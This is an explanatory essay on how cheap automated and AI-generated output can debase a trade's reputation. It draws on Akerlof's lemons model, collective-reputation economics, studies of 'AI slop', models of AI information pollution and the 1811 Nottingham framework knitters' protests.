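# How cheap automated output affects quality and the reputation of a trade

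## What does it mean to say that cheap work debases a trade?

Cheap work debases a trade when poor, cheaply made products lower buyers' expectations of everything the trade sells, including the work of people who still do it well. Economists treat this as an information problem, in which buyers who cannot tell good work from bad value all of it less. Craft workers made the complaint long before economists had a theory for it, and writers, programmers and scientists now make it about AI output.

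An early and unusually exact version of the claim that cheap work debases a trade comes from the stocking trade of the English Midlands. On 6 December 1811 the Nottingham Review, a local newspaper, explained why bands of knitters were smashing stocking frames, the knitting machines of their own trade. It reported that the knitters objected to the goods, not to the construction of the frames. It called the goods "of little worth", "deceptive to the eye" and "disreputable to the trade", and therefore "pregnant with the seeds of destruction". Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, quotes the passage and identifies the goods as "cut-ups", stockings that a worker cut from a flat sheet of knitted cloth and sewed together at the back. Older stockings came off the frame as a tube. The sheets came from wide frames, which knitters had long used for pantaloons without dispute. Falling piece rates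 and a slump in demand also contributed to the riots, so the newspaper's account is incomplete.

Each of the newspaper's phrases contains a claim that could be false. "Of little worth" means that the cheap work is worse than the work it replaces. "Deceptive to the eye" means that buyers cannot tell the difference when they buy. "Disreputable to the trade" means that buyers judge the sellers as a group, so one hosier's shoddy stockings hurt every hosier's reputation. "Seeds of destruction" means that good sellers therefore lose customers or have to accept lower prices. The complaint holds only if all four claims are true. If any is false, the trade may still be in trouble, but for some other reason.

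Quality debasement, in the strict sense, is a fall in the average quality of what a trade sells, caused by a cheaper way of making it. Cheap work is not always worse. Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016), in *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*, looked at two online groups of volunteers who subtitle foreign television series in Spanish. Drawing on earlier work by Orrego-Carmona, they saw no reason to believe that volunteer and professional subtitles differ significantly in quality. If they are right, the volunteers may take jobs from paid subtitlers without debasing subtitling.

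### What buyers can know, and whom they blame

How easily a seller can pass off bad work depends on the product. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an example of a product whose characteristics everybody knows, and clothes as one that buyers inspect before they pay. Economists call wine an experience good, meaning a product whose quality the buyer learns only after buying and using it. A stocking that looks sound in the shop but gives way at the seam a month later would be another.

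A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. A stranger in a city never finds out whether the taxi took the shortest route, and a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part. Both examples come from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), which uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is what one would expect if surgeons exploited ignorant patients, but it doesn't prove that they do, because doctors' families may be healthier.

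This difference affects how a trade gets a bad name. Customers find out fairly soon that an experience good is bad, but bad credence goods can circulate for years before anyone notices. Once buyers become suspicious, their own experience does little to reassure them.

Who gets blamed for bad work depends on whether buyers can tell the sellers apart. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) examines apples from Washington State. Most shoppers know the name of the state but not the grower, so they rely on a collective reputation, which is the quality buyers expect from a group of sellers they cannot tell apart, based on the group's past work. The "Washington Apple" sticker guarantees only where the fruit grew. The grading system pays growers for colour, shape and size, and a good-looking apple can still taste poor. After a bad apple, the shopper may eat fewer apples,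 change variety or switch to another fruit, and growers whose apples were fine lose sales too.

That spillover is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision, as when smoke from one garden's bonfire spoils the washing in the next. A reputation externality is the gain or loss that one seller's work causes to others who share its reputation. A grower who sends out excellent fruit, for example, also helps the neighbours. Winfree and McCluskey describe a dispute over the harmful kind. Apples lose acid and crispness after long storage, so the industry persuaded the state legislature to pass a general ban on fresh-market sales of the previous year's crop after 1 October. Evans Fruit Company, a packing house, sued, and a county judge ruled in its favour in 2002. A packer who sells old apples as fresh ones keeps the whole price, while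 every grower in the state shares the loss from disappointed customers.

Large packing houses such as Stemilt Growers put their own stickers on their fruit. The stickers provide traceability, the ability to link a piece of work to the person or firm that made it, so shoppers have less reason to blame the whole state for bad fruit.

Partial traceability is central to the economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). Tirole argues that a group's reputation reflects the average past behaviour of its members, and that it matters only when outsiders observe each member's record imperfectly. If they saw every record perfectly, the group's name would tell them nothing extra, and if they saw no records, no member would have a reason to protect the name. Someone other than the buyer can trace the work. People who buy a car do not know who built it, but the manufacturer does,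 and can dismiss a worker whose carelessness damages the brand. A trade of independent sellers often has nobody who can do this.

Buyers also decide which group to blame for a bad product, and sellers may not see themselves as part of that group. The shopper with the bad apple might blame Washington, the Red Delicious variety or apples in general. So when a trade complains that it has lost its good name, buyers may have a different group in mind.

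### A translator and four kinds of loss

Translation meets these conditions more easily than most work. Pym and colleagues point out that people commonly pay for a translation because they cannot produce one themselves, so they cannot check what they get. Free online machine translation then let anyone deliver something that looks right. Some fraudsters copied a real translator's CV, changed the e-mail address, won jobs with it and sent the client unedited machine output. By April 2014 a website that tracks these fraudsters had published 5,408 e-mail addresses. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), a survey of the province's professional translators, describes AI tools as disrupting the profession.

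Suppose a careful translator earns €100 for translating a short contract, and rivals begin to sell unchecked machine translations as professional work. A client buys one and sends it to a partner abroad, who complains that it reverses the meaning of a clause. The client decides that freelance translators are unreliable and offers the next one, who happens to be the careful translator, €70 for a similar job. Her €30 loss is a reputation externality, because it results from a text she never saw and the rival who sold that text bears none of it.

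If it happens often enough, she may give up freelancing, and so may others like her, which lowers the average further. Economists call the result a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Good sellers leave because buyers can't tell good from bad and so pay only for average quality. Pym and colleagues think something similar happened in the early years of ProZ.com, a website where translators bid for jobs. They write that prices fell and trustworthy translators left. They worked mainly from archived web pages, so their account is plausible but doesn't measure who left or why.

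She can also lose money without any damage to the reputation of translators. If every rival honestly labels the output as raw machine translation, and clients find it good enough for e-mails and brochures, nobody thinks worse of human translators. But many more texts now compete for the same budgets, so each earns less. This effect is called dilution, and it doesn't depend on what buyers think of the trade. Dilution is much harder to present as a wrong because the clients are better off.

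She also used to win new clients with a sample page. A fluent sample showed her ability because less able translators found it harder to produce one. Now that a machine can write one for anybody, it no longer sets her apart. Clients may still believe that most translators are excellent, but they have no way of knowing whether she is. This hardly affects a translator with twenty loyal clients, but it hurts one who is just starting out and has nothing else to show.

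Finally, clients may keep buying from her and pay a second linguist €25 to read every text she delivers. If the client has €100 to spend on the job, €75 is left for her. The checking cost is the time and money a recipient spends finding out whether work is sound, and honest sellers bear part of it even when the checks find nothing wrong. Translation agencies bear it too. One company reported receiving ten CVs in a day, eight of them fake, and somebody had to examine all ten.

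These losses make one another worse. When samples no longer show how good a seller is, bad work is harder to spot, and clients who have met bad work check more. But at least in simple cases, the losses affect a market differently. When a trade's reputation falls, clients spend less on it altogether. Dilution need not reduce total spending, though it spreads the money over more works. The loss of signals brings the earnings of good and mediocre sellers closer together, and checking costs open a gap between what clients spend and what translators receive. Reliable labels showing who made each text, and how, would greatly reduce the reputation externality but would not reduce dilution. A fall in translators' incomes since the arrival of machine translation is therefore not enough to show that bad work ruined their reputation.

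### What people mean by slop

The common word for cheap AI output, "slop", does not separate these effects either. Li and Banks (*Defective, Amplified, Contested*, 2026) trace the word to about 1400. In the 2010s, users of anonymous internet forums applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy, and after image generators arrived it became associated with AI. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for online content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence".

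To find out what ordinary users mean by "AI slop", Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase from six Reddit forums. They sorted them by theme, allowing a single post to count under several. Defects in the content came up most often, with 305 mentions. Of these, 108 concerned visible faults such as fused limbs and misspelt signs, 92 cruel or immoral scenes, 63 incoherent plots and 39 falsehoods. Users objected to the machine origin itself in 35 cases. There were 110 complaints about the platforms that push such material, and 103 mentions of resistance to it. In 68 cases people said they enjoyed it. Li and Banks accordingly define slop as AI-generated content with built-in defects, which platforms' incentives help to spread and about which audiences disagree.

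The counts cover people who already use the phrase and care enough to argue about it online, so they don't measure public opinion. They do show that the complaint combines several different objections. A cartoon cat with human fingers may be worthless, but it deceives hardly anyone. The falsehoods are closer to what the knitters had in mind. One user described parents who abandoned prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements. Objections to machine origin are not about quality, and the 43 complaints about cluttered feeds are closer to dilution. Users who wrote about a ruined reputation meant that of the platforms, not of the people who make videos.

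Some scholars think critics are too dismissive of cheap automated work. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that slop keeps spreading because it meets a demand that human makers cannot. Many people would enjoy content so specialised that its audience is too small to cover the cost of making it. When that cost drops almost to zero, the result does not have to be very good to be worth having. Their examples include a conversation with a simulated racing driver and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon. They add that critics have misjudged cheap culture before. The art critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch in 1939, but there is now a museum devoted to Rockwell's work.

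Kommers and colleagues argue from economic reasoning and historical analogy, without measuring what anyone gains. Li and Banks note that TikTok pays creators by the view, and when platforms do this, abundant supply is weak evidence of demand. Still, the argument limits what can count as debasement. A person who wants a cheap, odd picture and knows how it was made has not been cheated, and the transaction does not harm any illustrator's reputation.

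Kommers and colleagues list three features of typical slop. It takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, it suits mass production, and it has what they call superficial competence, meaning that it has the kind of surface that once required real skill but little substance. Superficial competence is close to the knitters' "deceptive to the eye". It does little harm in the moon picture, because the person who ordered the picture is also the one who looks at it. It does more harm in a grammatical but empty work memo, because the reader did not ask for the memo and has to read to the end to learn that it is empty.

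## How can one seller's bad work lower the price of another's?

Suppose a good piece of work is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while a bad piece is worth 40 and costs 5. Buyers cannot tell them apart until they have paid. They know roughly how common bad work is, though, and competition among them pushes the price up to what an average piece is worth. That price is 100 minus 60 times the bad share, so if a fifth of the pieces are bad, everything sells for 88. A good seller, who earned 20 on each piece when all the work was good, now earns 8. A bad seller earns 83 on each piece, compared with 35 if buyers could tell the work was bad.

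When bad work passes one third of the market, the price drops below 80 and good sellers stop selling. Buyers then know that only bad work is left, so they pay 40. Bad sellers lose too, because just before the collapse they were making a profit of 75 on each piece.

The argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which applies it to used cars. Akerlof compares the loss of good sellers with Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. The comparison is imperfect because people who hoard good coins and spend bad ones can presumably tell them apart, while buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad.

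When there are many grades of quality, the market can disappear. Akerlof supposes that car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't judge the quality of individual cars, so they will pay only what the average car on offer is worth to them. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At a price of 0.75, owners of the best of those cars won't sell, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

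In the first example, a seller in a market of a hundred pieces saves 75 by switching one piece from good work to bad. The bad share rises by one percentage point, so the price of every piece falls by 0.60. The seller who switched loses 0.60, and the sellers of the other 99 pieces lose 59.40 between them, which is the reputation externality. Akerlof makes the general point that where buyers judge by an average, most of the return to good quality goes to the group.

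Once the good sellers have gone, buyers pay 40 for work worth 40, so they are no longer being cheated. But the market has lost the 20 of value that each good piece created. Complaints and refunds would not reveal that loss, which Akerlof counts as the major cost of dishonesty. The loss comes from buyers being unable to tell good work from bad, not from cheap work itself. Here a bad piece creates more value than a good one, 35 against 20, and the market would have room for both if buyers could tell them apart.

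Akerlof lists some institutions that keep such markets from collapsing. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by not buying again. A chain restaurant on a highway offers travelers a hamburger they already know in a place where they have no other information. Licensing keeps some sellers out.

### When sellers choose how good to be

In Akerlof's model, each car is good or bad before anyone tries to sell it, but a translator decides how carefully to work. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, interpret Akerlof's market as a case of collective reputation in which quality is fixed. In Winfree and McCluskey's model, built with Washington apples in mind, sellers choose the quality of their goods.

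There are N identical firms, each selling one unit per period, and buyers cannot link a unit to its maker. Everything sells at a price p(R), which rises with the shared reputation R. A unit of quality q costs c(q) to make, and each further step up in quality costs more than the last. Reputation moves towards average quality with a delay:

change in R = s × (average quality − R)

Here s is the speed at which buyers learn. When s is high, a fall in quality lowers the price almost at once, but when s is low, firms can benefit for years from their past reputation.

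When N firms share a reputation based on their average quality, a firm that improves its product pays the whole cost but gets only 1/N of the return, because the average rises by only 1/N of the improvement. A firm that cuts corners keeps all the savings and suffers only 1/N of the damage. Winfree and McCluskey say that such a firm "extracts" reputation, and they treat the shared reputation as a common resource, like a fishery that no single fisher has reason to conserve.

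In the steady state, when reputation has caught up with quality, their model gives

p'(R) = (1 + rN/s) c'(q)

The left side is the rise in price from one more unit of reputation, c'(q) is the cost of one more unit of quality, and r is the discount rate, which measures how strongly firms prefer money now to money later. If p = 10R, c = q²/2, and r/s = 0.1, then q = 10/(1 + 0.1N).

| Firms sharing the name | Quality | Profit per firm |
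|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 8.7 |

The hundred firms are as able as the single firm. All of them would be better off if they all did better work, but no firm gains by being the first to improve.

The number of firms, N, and the speed at which buyers learn, s, enter the formula only as a ratio, so ten firms whose buyers learn ten times more slowly behave like a hundred firms with buyers who learn at the original speed. This is a problem for credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase. If an error in a translated contract surfaces three years later, or never, a small trade can have as little incentive to do good work as a large one.

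The exact figures rest on a doubtful step. Winfree and McCluskey assume that each firm expects its rivals to raise their quality by one unit whenever the group's reputation rises by one unit. They infer this from quality being equal to reputation in the steady state, but quality need not change one for one with reputation just because the two are equal there. In the worked example, firms have no reason to respond this way, because a unit of reputation adds 10 to the price at any level of reputation. If each firm instead takes its rivals' quality as given, as Winfree and McCluskey assume when they analyse a firm that cheats on an agreement, the condition becomes p' = N(1 + r/s)c'. A single firm still chooses a quality of 9.1, but each of ten firms chooses 0.9 and each of a hundred chooses 0.09.

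In both versions of the formula, quality falls as the number of firms grows. In the original, very fast learning from reviews removes the problem however many firms there are, but in the alternative it does almost nothing because each of the N firms still gets only 1/N of the return.

### The case for a minimum standard

A rule that held all hundred firms to the quality a single firm would choose would raise each firm's profit from 8.7 to 49.6. Every firm would support the rule but would also like to be the only one to break it, so somebody has to inspect the goods. Winfree and McCluskey suggest inspecting early in the supply chain, when the producer hands over the goods. Machines can already do much of this inspection for apples, since an acoustic sensor measures firmness and an infrared sorter measures soluble solids, a guide to sweetness. Few trades that sell words or pictures have equivalent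 tools.

Without an inspector, firms could threaten that if their shared reputation fell below an agreed level, they would all drop to low quality for a while as punishment. Price cartels use similar threats, but here the bad reputation would outlast the punishment. Cartels are also hard to hold together when they have many members, so Winfree and McCluskey suggest that minimum standards may suit large groups better.

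Competition authorities tend to distrust minimum quality standards. McQuade and colleagues quote the US Department of Justice, which opposed one for Michigan tart cherries because the industry's board could vary it with the size of the crop and so control supply. In their model, firms choose both the quantity and the quality of what they sell. If the value buyers put on quality does not depend on the quantity sold, tightening a standard raises output and welfare until the standard reaches the socially best level. Tightening it further lowers both, as the Department feared.

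They also consider the case where buyers know a product's country of origin but not its maker. In that case, countries with more exporting firms sell lower quality at lower prices, as expected from the 1/N argument. If one country then imposes a minimum standard on its own exporters, buyers gain, its firms earn more and firms in unregulated countries earn less. A group that can get buyers to see it as separate can therefore gain by disciplining its members, even if the rest of the trade does nothing.

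### Why a bad name can outlast the people who earned it

In Winfree and McCluskey's model, the reputation recovers if quality does. Tirole shows how a brief lapse can prevent quality itself from recovering. He wrote mainly about corruption, but the mechanism also applies to a trade.

Some sellers always do honest work, some always cheat, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of future trust. In each period, every seller meets a new buyer, who offers either a job that requires trust or a lesser job in which cheating does less damage. If the seller has cheated before, the buyer may not know. Some sellers leave each period and newcomers replace them. Buyers cannot tell a newcomer from an established seller whose past cheating they haven't heard about.

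These figures are invented but satisfy Tirole's conditions. Of the sellers, 20 per cent are honest, 10 per cent are cheats and 70 per cent are opportunists. Each year, 10 per cent of sellers leave. Once a seller has cheated, there is a 50 per cent chance each year that the buyer knows. Buyers offer the better job only if they are at least 75 per cent sure of honest work. That job is worth 10 more to the seller than the lesser one, cheating brings in an extra 2 a year, and sellers value next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's.

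If the opportunists behave, a seller with no known misdeeds has a 94 per cent chance of doing honest work. Buyers trust such sellers, and the opportunists have good reason to keep behaving, because cheating would gain them 2 a year but cost them an average of 5 a year from the next year on.

Now suppose that an unusual temptation leads every opportunist to cheat for a single year. After the temptation disappears, those who gave in keep cheating, because they already have an even chance of being exposed each year and further cheating does not increase it.

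The lapse also affects newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. In the first year after it, a seller with no known misdeeds has only a 42 per cent chance of doing honest work, even if every opportunist among the newcomers behaves. That figure does not pass 75 per cent again until the ninth year, when enough of the old cheats have left. A newcomer therefore gets lesser jobs for eight years, whatever he or she does. Cheating through those years is worth about 8.3 in today's money, while a clean record can bring at most about 4.2 afterwards. Opportunistic newcomers therefore cheat too, so the number of cheats never shrinks and the recovery in the ninth year never happens. The next year's newcomers face the same choice.

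Tirole (1996) calls the distrust that newcomers inherit "an original sin of their elders". A one-year crackdown does not end it, because newcomers still expect years of suspicion afterward. Only a long enough run of clean years would restore trust, and Tirole works out when a group can rebuild its reputation.

Tirole presents the lasting damage as an example, not a general law. It depends on buyers not knowing how long a seller has been in the trade. If newcomers could prove that they arrived after the scandal, they would have a reason to stay honest. In online markets, though, a new account is weak evidence of that because anyone can open one. Tirole also applies the model to a firm that has lost its good reputation through lax management. If the firm cannot tell its careful workers from its careless ones, its only way to recover its reputation may be to dismiss them all.

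### What cheap automation changes

The cost of poor work matters most relative to the cost of good work. If a bad piece in the first example cost 60 instead of 5, cheating would still be profitable while good work kept the price up. But once the good sellers left and the price fell to 40, the bad sellers would have to leave too because they could not cover their costs, whereas at a cost of 5 they can stay indefinitely.

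Automation lowers quality in Winfree and McCluskey's model when it cuts the cost of bad work by more than the cost of good work, because sellers then save more by cutting corners. If the cost of bad work falls from 60 to 5 while good work still costs 80, the saving rises from 20 to 75. If automation took 4 off the cost of every piece, the saving would not change and sellers would choose the same quality. If AI cut the cost of good work by more than the cost of bad work, the same reasoning would predict better quality. Which of these happens may well differ from trade to trade.

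Automation also changes how much one seller can produce, which Winfree and McCluskey hold fixed. Suppose that ninety-nine careful sellers each make one piece a week and one careless seller makes fifty. Only 1 per cent of sellers are bad, but bad work is just over a third of the market, and in the first example that share is enough to drive the careful sellers out. A seller with a third of the output also bears a third of the fall in price, so a large producer has more reason for restraint than a small one. This applies only to producers who expect to stay, because someone who plans to sell for a month and then reopen under another name has, in effect, a very high discount rate.

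In *Collective Reputation, Entry and Minimum Quality Standard*, Rouvière and Soubeyran (2008) let the number of sellers respond to profit, unlike Tirole or Winfree and McCluskey. In their model a firm pays a fixed cost to enter and then chooses its quality. The industry keeps its good reputation with a probability that rises with average quality, and if it loses that reputation nobody buys. They had food scares in mind, such as the 2006 spinach outbreak, which hurt every US grower although only one had supplied contaminated spinach.

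More firms mean lower quality for two reasons. Each firm gets a smaller share of the return on its own care, and competition lowers the price, so firms gain less from protecting a good reputation. Cheaper entry brings in more firms, and when entry is free, too many come in. This supports the common complaint that AI has let too many people into a trade, but Rouvière and Soubeyran do not recommend restricting entry. A cap on the number of firms would raise prices and weaken free-riding without ending it.

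They prefer a minimum standard. A moderate standard unexpectedly attracts firms, because it improves the trade's shared reputation and makes the trade more profitable. The number of firms is highest when the standard equals the quality that firms would choose if they could agree. Only a much stricter standard leaves fewer firms than there would be with none. The model assumes that a regulator can measure quality and enforce the standard at no cost.

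Both models also leave out part of the knitters' complaint of 1811, which, like a translator's today, involves sellers who could cut corners, some of whom refuse. Winfree and McCluskey's firms are identical, so quality falls at all of them together and there are no careful sellers for careless ones to harm. Akerlof's model has both kinds of seller, but they can't choose how well to work.

### When a shared name raises quality

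A shared name can also help sellers. Makers of champagne and Parma ham share one willingly, and buyers pay extra for it. In *Collective Brands*, Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) attribute this to buyers knowing little about small producers.

In their model each firm decides once whether to invest in quality. Able firms that invest usually make a good product, and all other firms do so less often. Later buyers know the quality of only one earlier item from each firm. One good item is weak evidence, so it raises the price only a little, and investing may not be worth the money. If several able firms sell under one name, buyers have several items to judge by, so a good record raises the price more. However, each firm may then leave the investing to the others.

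An earlier version, *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011), works through an example in which the brand cannot check on its members. Ten of the forty firms are able, meaning that investing raises their chance of making a good product from 40 to 95 per cent. The other thirty always have a 40 per cent chance. Investing costs 0.14, on a scale where a good product is worth 1. An able firm on its own gains about 0.12 from investing, so it doesn't invest. In a brand of three able firms, each gains 0.19, so all three invest. The gain exceeds the cost for brands of two to five members, but not for a brand of six, because each member has too much incentive to free-ride on the others' investment.

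If a brand can detect and expel members who do not invest, a larger brand always gives its members a stronger incentive to invest. If it needs an outside auditor to do this, it must be large enough for the higher price to cover the auditor's fee.

Making sellers traceable can lower quality. In the example, a rule that made every firm sell only under its own name would end investment in quality, because no firm could build a strong enough record alone. Shared names help when each seller produces too little for buyers to learn much about its work.

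Fishman and colleagues cite two studies that fit the model, although neither tests it directly. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Lünser, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when buyers knew only the record of the seller they had bought from. Average quality in the experiment fell as the number of sellers rose. Castriota and Delmastro found that an Italian wine brand's reputation rose with the number of bottles and fell with the number of producers.

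Fishman and colleagues do not overturn Winfree and McCluskey's argument, because their model covers a different situation. It assumes that firms can recognise one another's ability even though buyers cannot, so good firms end up in brands with other good firms. Nobody selects the members of a trade this way. Anyone can call themselves a freelance translator or illustrator, and thousands do, whereas the unmonitored brand in the example stops working at six members. The model therefore gives more support to a small guild or studio whose members know each other's work than to a whole profession relying on its common name.

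### Two models built for AI

Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang have written two papers that apply this kind of economics to generative AI. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a market in which producers use AI and skilled labour to make either good or poor content. A single platform decides how hard to moderate and how widely to show each kind. Readers get an unreliable hint about quality and can pay to check.

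Zhang and Zhang's central assumption concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a producer swaps one input for another when prices change. They assume it is above 1 for poor content, so AI replaces people, and below 1 for good content, so AI and people work best together. From this they conclude that cheaper AI lowers the cost of poor content more than that of good content. With their simulation's settings, a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of poor content by about 0.88 per cent and that of good content by about 0.27 per cent.

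The stated assumption guarantees the claimed ordering only once AI is cheap enough. The saving from cheaper AI depends on AI's share of the cost, and so on how much AI each kind of content already uses. If good content relied heavily on AI and poor content hardly used it, cheaper AI could at first favour good content.

Zhang and Zhang call the resulting market a "Polluted Information Equilibrium" and identify three failures in it. Producers of poor content ignore the harm it does to readers and to general trust. The platform profits from engagement, so it may moderate too little. Readers check too little because some of the benefit of their checking goes to other readers. The abstract describes the equilibrium as unique, but the theorem proves only that one exists.

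The paper's most striking claim is that cheaper AI lowers total welfare. The proof does not settle this, because it applies a theorem about optimal choices to a market that the paper has just shown to be inefficient. In the simulations, cheaper AI clearly draws more attention to poor content, whose share of attention rises from 0.568 to 0.954 when the cost of AI falls from 1.4 to 0.6. The link to lower welfare is weak, with a correlation of only 0.167 between AI's cost and welfare. The model also defines poor content as harmful, so it does not allow for a cheap picture that somebody enjoys.

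Good producers' income per item depends on advertising revenue and on how widely the platform shows their work, not directly on readers' trust. So the flood does not damage them in the way the knitters described, either.

The other paper, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), departs even further from Akerlof because buyers can see quality. In the model, human makers' costs rise more and more steeply with quality, while AI produces work very cheaply up to a quality ceiling that it cannot exceed. Each buyer's satisfaction falls by β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI output, β is how much the clutter bothers buyers and η is a scaling factor. This penalty is the same for every buyer and does not depend on the quality of the AI output.

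Under these assumptions, Zhang and Zhang show that the least skilled makers leave the market, a middle group adopts AI, and the most skilled keep working by hand. Nobody makes work just above the best quality AI can reach, because making it by hand costs far more than the small gain in quality is worth. The price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 and its share of potential buyers from 14.4 to 12.8 per cent, while AI output sells at 1.10 to another 35.4 per cent.

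In the model, human makers lose about a quarter of their revenue to cheaper competition and congestion, which is related to dilution, and not to a damaged reputation. The penalty applies equally to buyers of human work and buyers of AI work, so it cannot make anyone switch from one to the other, but it does keep some people out of the market altogether.

Total welfare in the baseline rises by 261 per cent, mostly because many people who could not afford human work now buy something. Welfare falls only if β, which measures how much buyers mind the clutter, is high enough. When β is 0.5, more AI always raises welfare, and when it is 2.5 or more, welfare drops sharply as AI spreads. The stated reason for setting β at 2.0 in the baseline is that this produces a curve that first rises and then falls. Too much AI output can therefore lower welfare in the model, but how much depends on β, which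 nobody has measured.

The paper also simulates the transition, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of human creators falls almost to zero and then settles at about 18 per cent of its starting level. Zhang and Zhang chose the settings with a search that ruled out cases in which no human creators survived, so the simulation doesn't show that some would survive. The collapse before the recovery is more interesting because the search didn't require it. It happens because incomes drop at once, while people take time to learn new skills.

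McQuade and colleagues prove that firms sharing a reputation will not mix good and bad work if each step up in quality costs more than the one before. A very cheap AI option with limited quality breaks that condition, so a seller might do best by mixing some machine-made pieces in with careful ones. Zhang and Zhang do not consider this possibility.

Both papers propose a tax. The 2025 paper would tax poor content by the amount of harm that one more piece does, including harm to trust. Collecting the tax requires telling poor content from good, which buyers in these markets cannot do. A regulator with better tools might be able to, but if it could do so cheaply, publishing the results might help more than the tax.

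The 2026 version avoids that difficulty by taxing all AI output by volume, at a rate of βη/(1 + ηD) per unit. It taxes a careful AI-assisted translation as much as a careless one. The rate falls as the volume, D, grows, because the penalty is logarithmic and each extra piece adds less nuisance than the last. With β = 2 and η = 1, the tax is 1 when D is 1 and 0.5 when D is 3. If clutter became worse at an increasing rate, as it might when people give up searching, the right tax would rise with volume. Zhang and Zhang suggest a label for verified humans as an alternative, arguing that it would make good work easier to find.

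Both the type and the size of a charge matter. In *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms*, Winfree and McCluskey (2020) compare the fees that a platform can charge sellers who partly share its reputation. Fixed fees and fees per item sold do not hurt quality, though they increase market power. Fees that depend on the price lower quality, because a percentage commission takes part of the extra price that good work earns and leaves the seller with the full cost of making it. In the example of ten apple firms, a 20 per cent commission would lower quality from 5 to 4. In the 2025 simulation, Zhang and Zhang represent their tax by raising the platform's percentage cut of producers' revenue. Pollution falls, but the charge applies to good and poor content alike.

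## What did the framework knitters say was happening to their trade, and were they right?

The framework knitters said that greedy hosiers were ruining the trade by selling shoddy goods as sound ones. They were probably right about lace. Their case against cheap stockings was weaker, and they never produced good evidence that buyers had turned against Nottingham's goods as a whole.

Hosiers were merchants who gave out work to knitters and paid them by the piece. Most knitters lived in villages and rented their frames by the week. To make a full-fashioned stocking, a knitter shaped the fabric by hand on the frame. Textile Ranger's *Happy Feet* (2012) quotes a 1914 handbook on how later machines did this automatically, dropping stitches at the ankle so that the fabric narrowed to fit the leg. The old frames made a flat piece, though Randall calls it a tube, and somebody joined its edges afterwards.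 Those edges were selvedges, finished sides that do not unravel.

Knitting Together, a website on the history of the knitting industry, dates the wide frame to 1776. The frame had more needles in a row, so it made wider cloth. Stockings cut from this cloth, called cut-ups, depended on their seams in a way that fashioned stockings did not, because the cutting went through the loops. Cut-ups took less time and skill to make, and hosiers paid less for them. Women and apprentices could learn to work the wide frame with little training. Knitters had accepted the frame for pantaloons, but they objected when hosiers began using it for stockings early in the nineteenth century.

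### The attacks of 1811

The knitters believed the law was on their side. In the 1660s Charles II had granted a charter to the Framework Knitters' Company. As the knitters read it, only "full-wrought hose" was legal. The charter also provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles".

Early in 1811, as Randall recounts, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. On 11 March knitters marched into Nottingham to put their grievances to the hosiers, and later that day a crowd at Arnold smashed about fifty frames. A fortnight of further attacks persuaded the hosiers to hold a public meeting, which recommended that everyone pay the old prices for full-fashioned work.

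That agreement held through the summer and broke down in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. On 10 November attackers forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell and smashed all the wide frames. They left the standard frames alone but also broke the furniture. By the end of the month knitters were breaking frames whose owners paid reduced rates, and some that women worked. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' letters, lists a second grievance beside cut-ups, the employment of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. The knitters wanted to control who did the work and at what price, as well as its quality. One hosier received a threatening letter with a demand for "full fashion full price and proper size".

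A poster of November 1811 came closest to describing what economists now call a reputation externality. It accused Charles Lacy, a Nottingham hosier, of making "fraudulent" cotton net from a single thread. According to the poster, Lacy had made £15,000 from it, ruined the trade and reduced seven hundred workers to poverty. But Lacy's net could have ruined the workers either by making buyers distrust all Nottingham lace or simply by being cheaper than theirs.

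In January 1812 a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" again cited the charter as authority for breaking frames. Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death, and by spring the attacks had mostly stopped. Knitting Together reports that more than eight hundred frames had been destroyed by then.

### Henson's Bill

The knitters' committee, led by one of them, Gravener Henson, collected signatures and lobbied Parliament for a Bill to prevent "Frauds and Abuses" in the trade and in the payment of its workers. In May 1812 a select committee of MPs began to hear witnesses.

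Luddite Bicentenary's *13th May 1812* (2012), a web post summarising that day's minutes, covers the evidence of the first witness, Thomas Large, who had been a knitter for 17 years. He complained most about single-press lace, which lost its shape after washing and had only one loop where better lace had two. He said some manufacturers had sold it as the best available and made huge profits. He also told the committee that 1,200 frames had been at work in 1807 and only 150 still were. He must have meant one branch of the industry, because Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission* gives a total of 29,595 frames in 1812.

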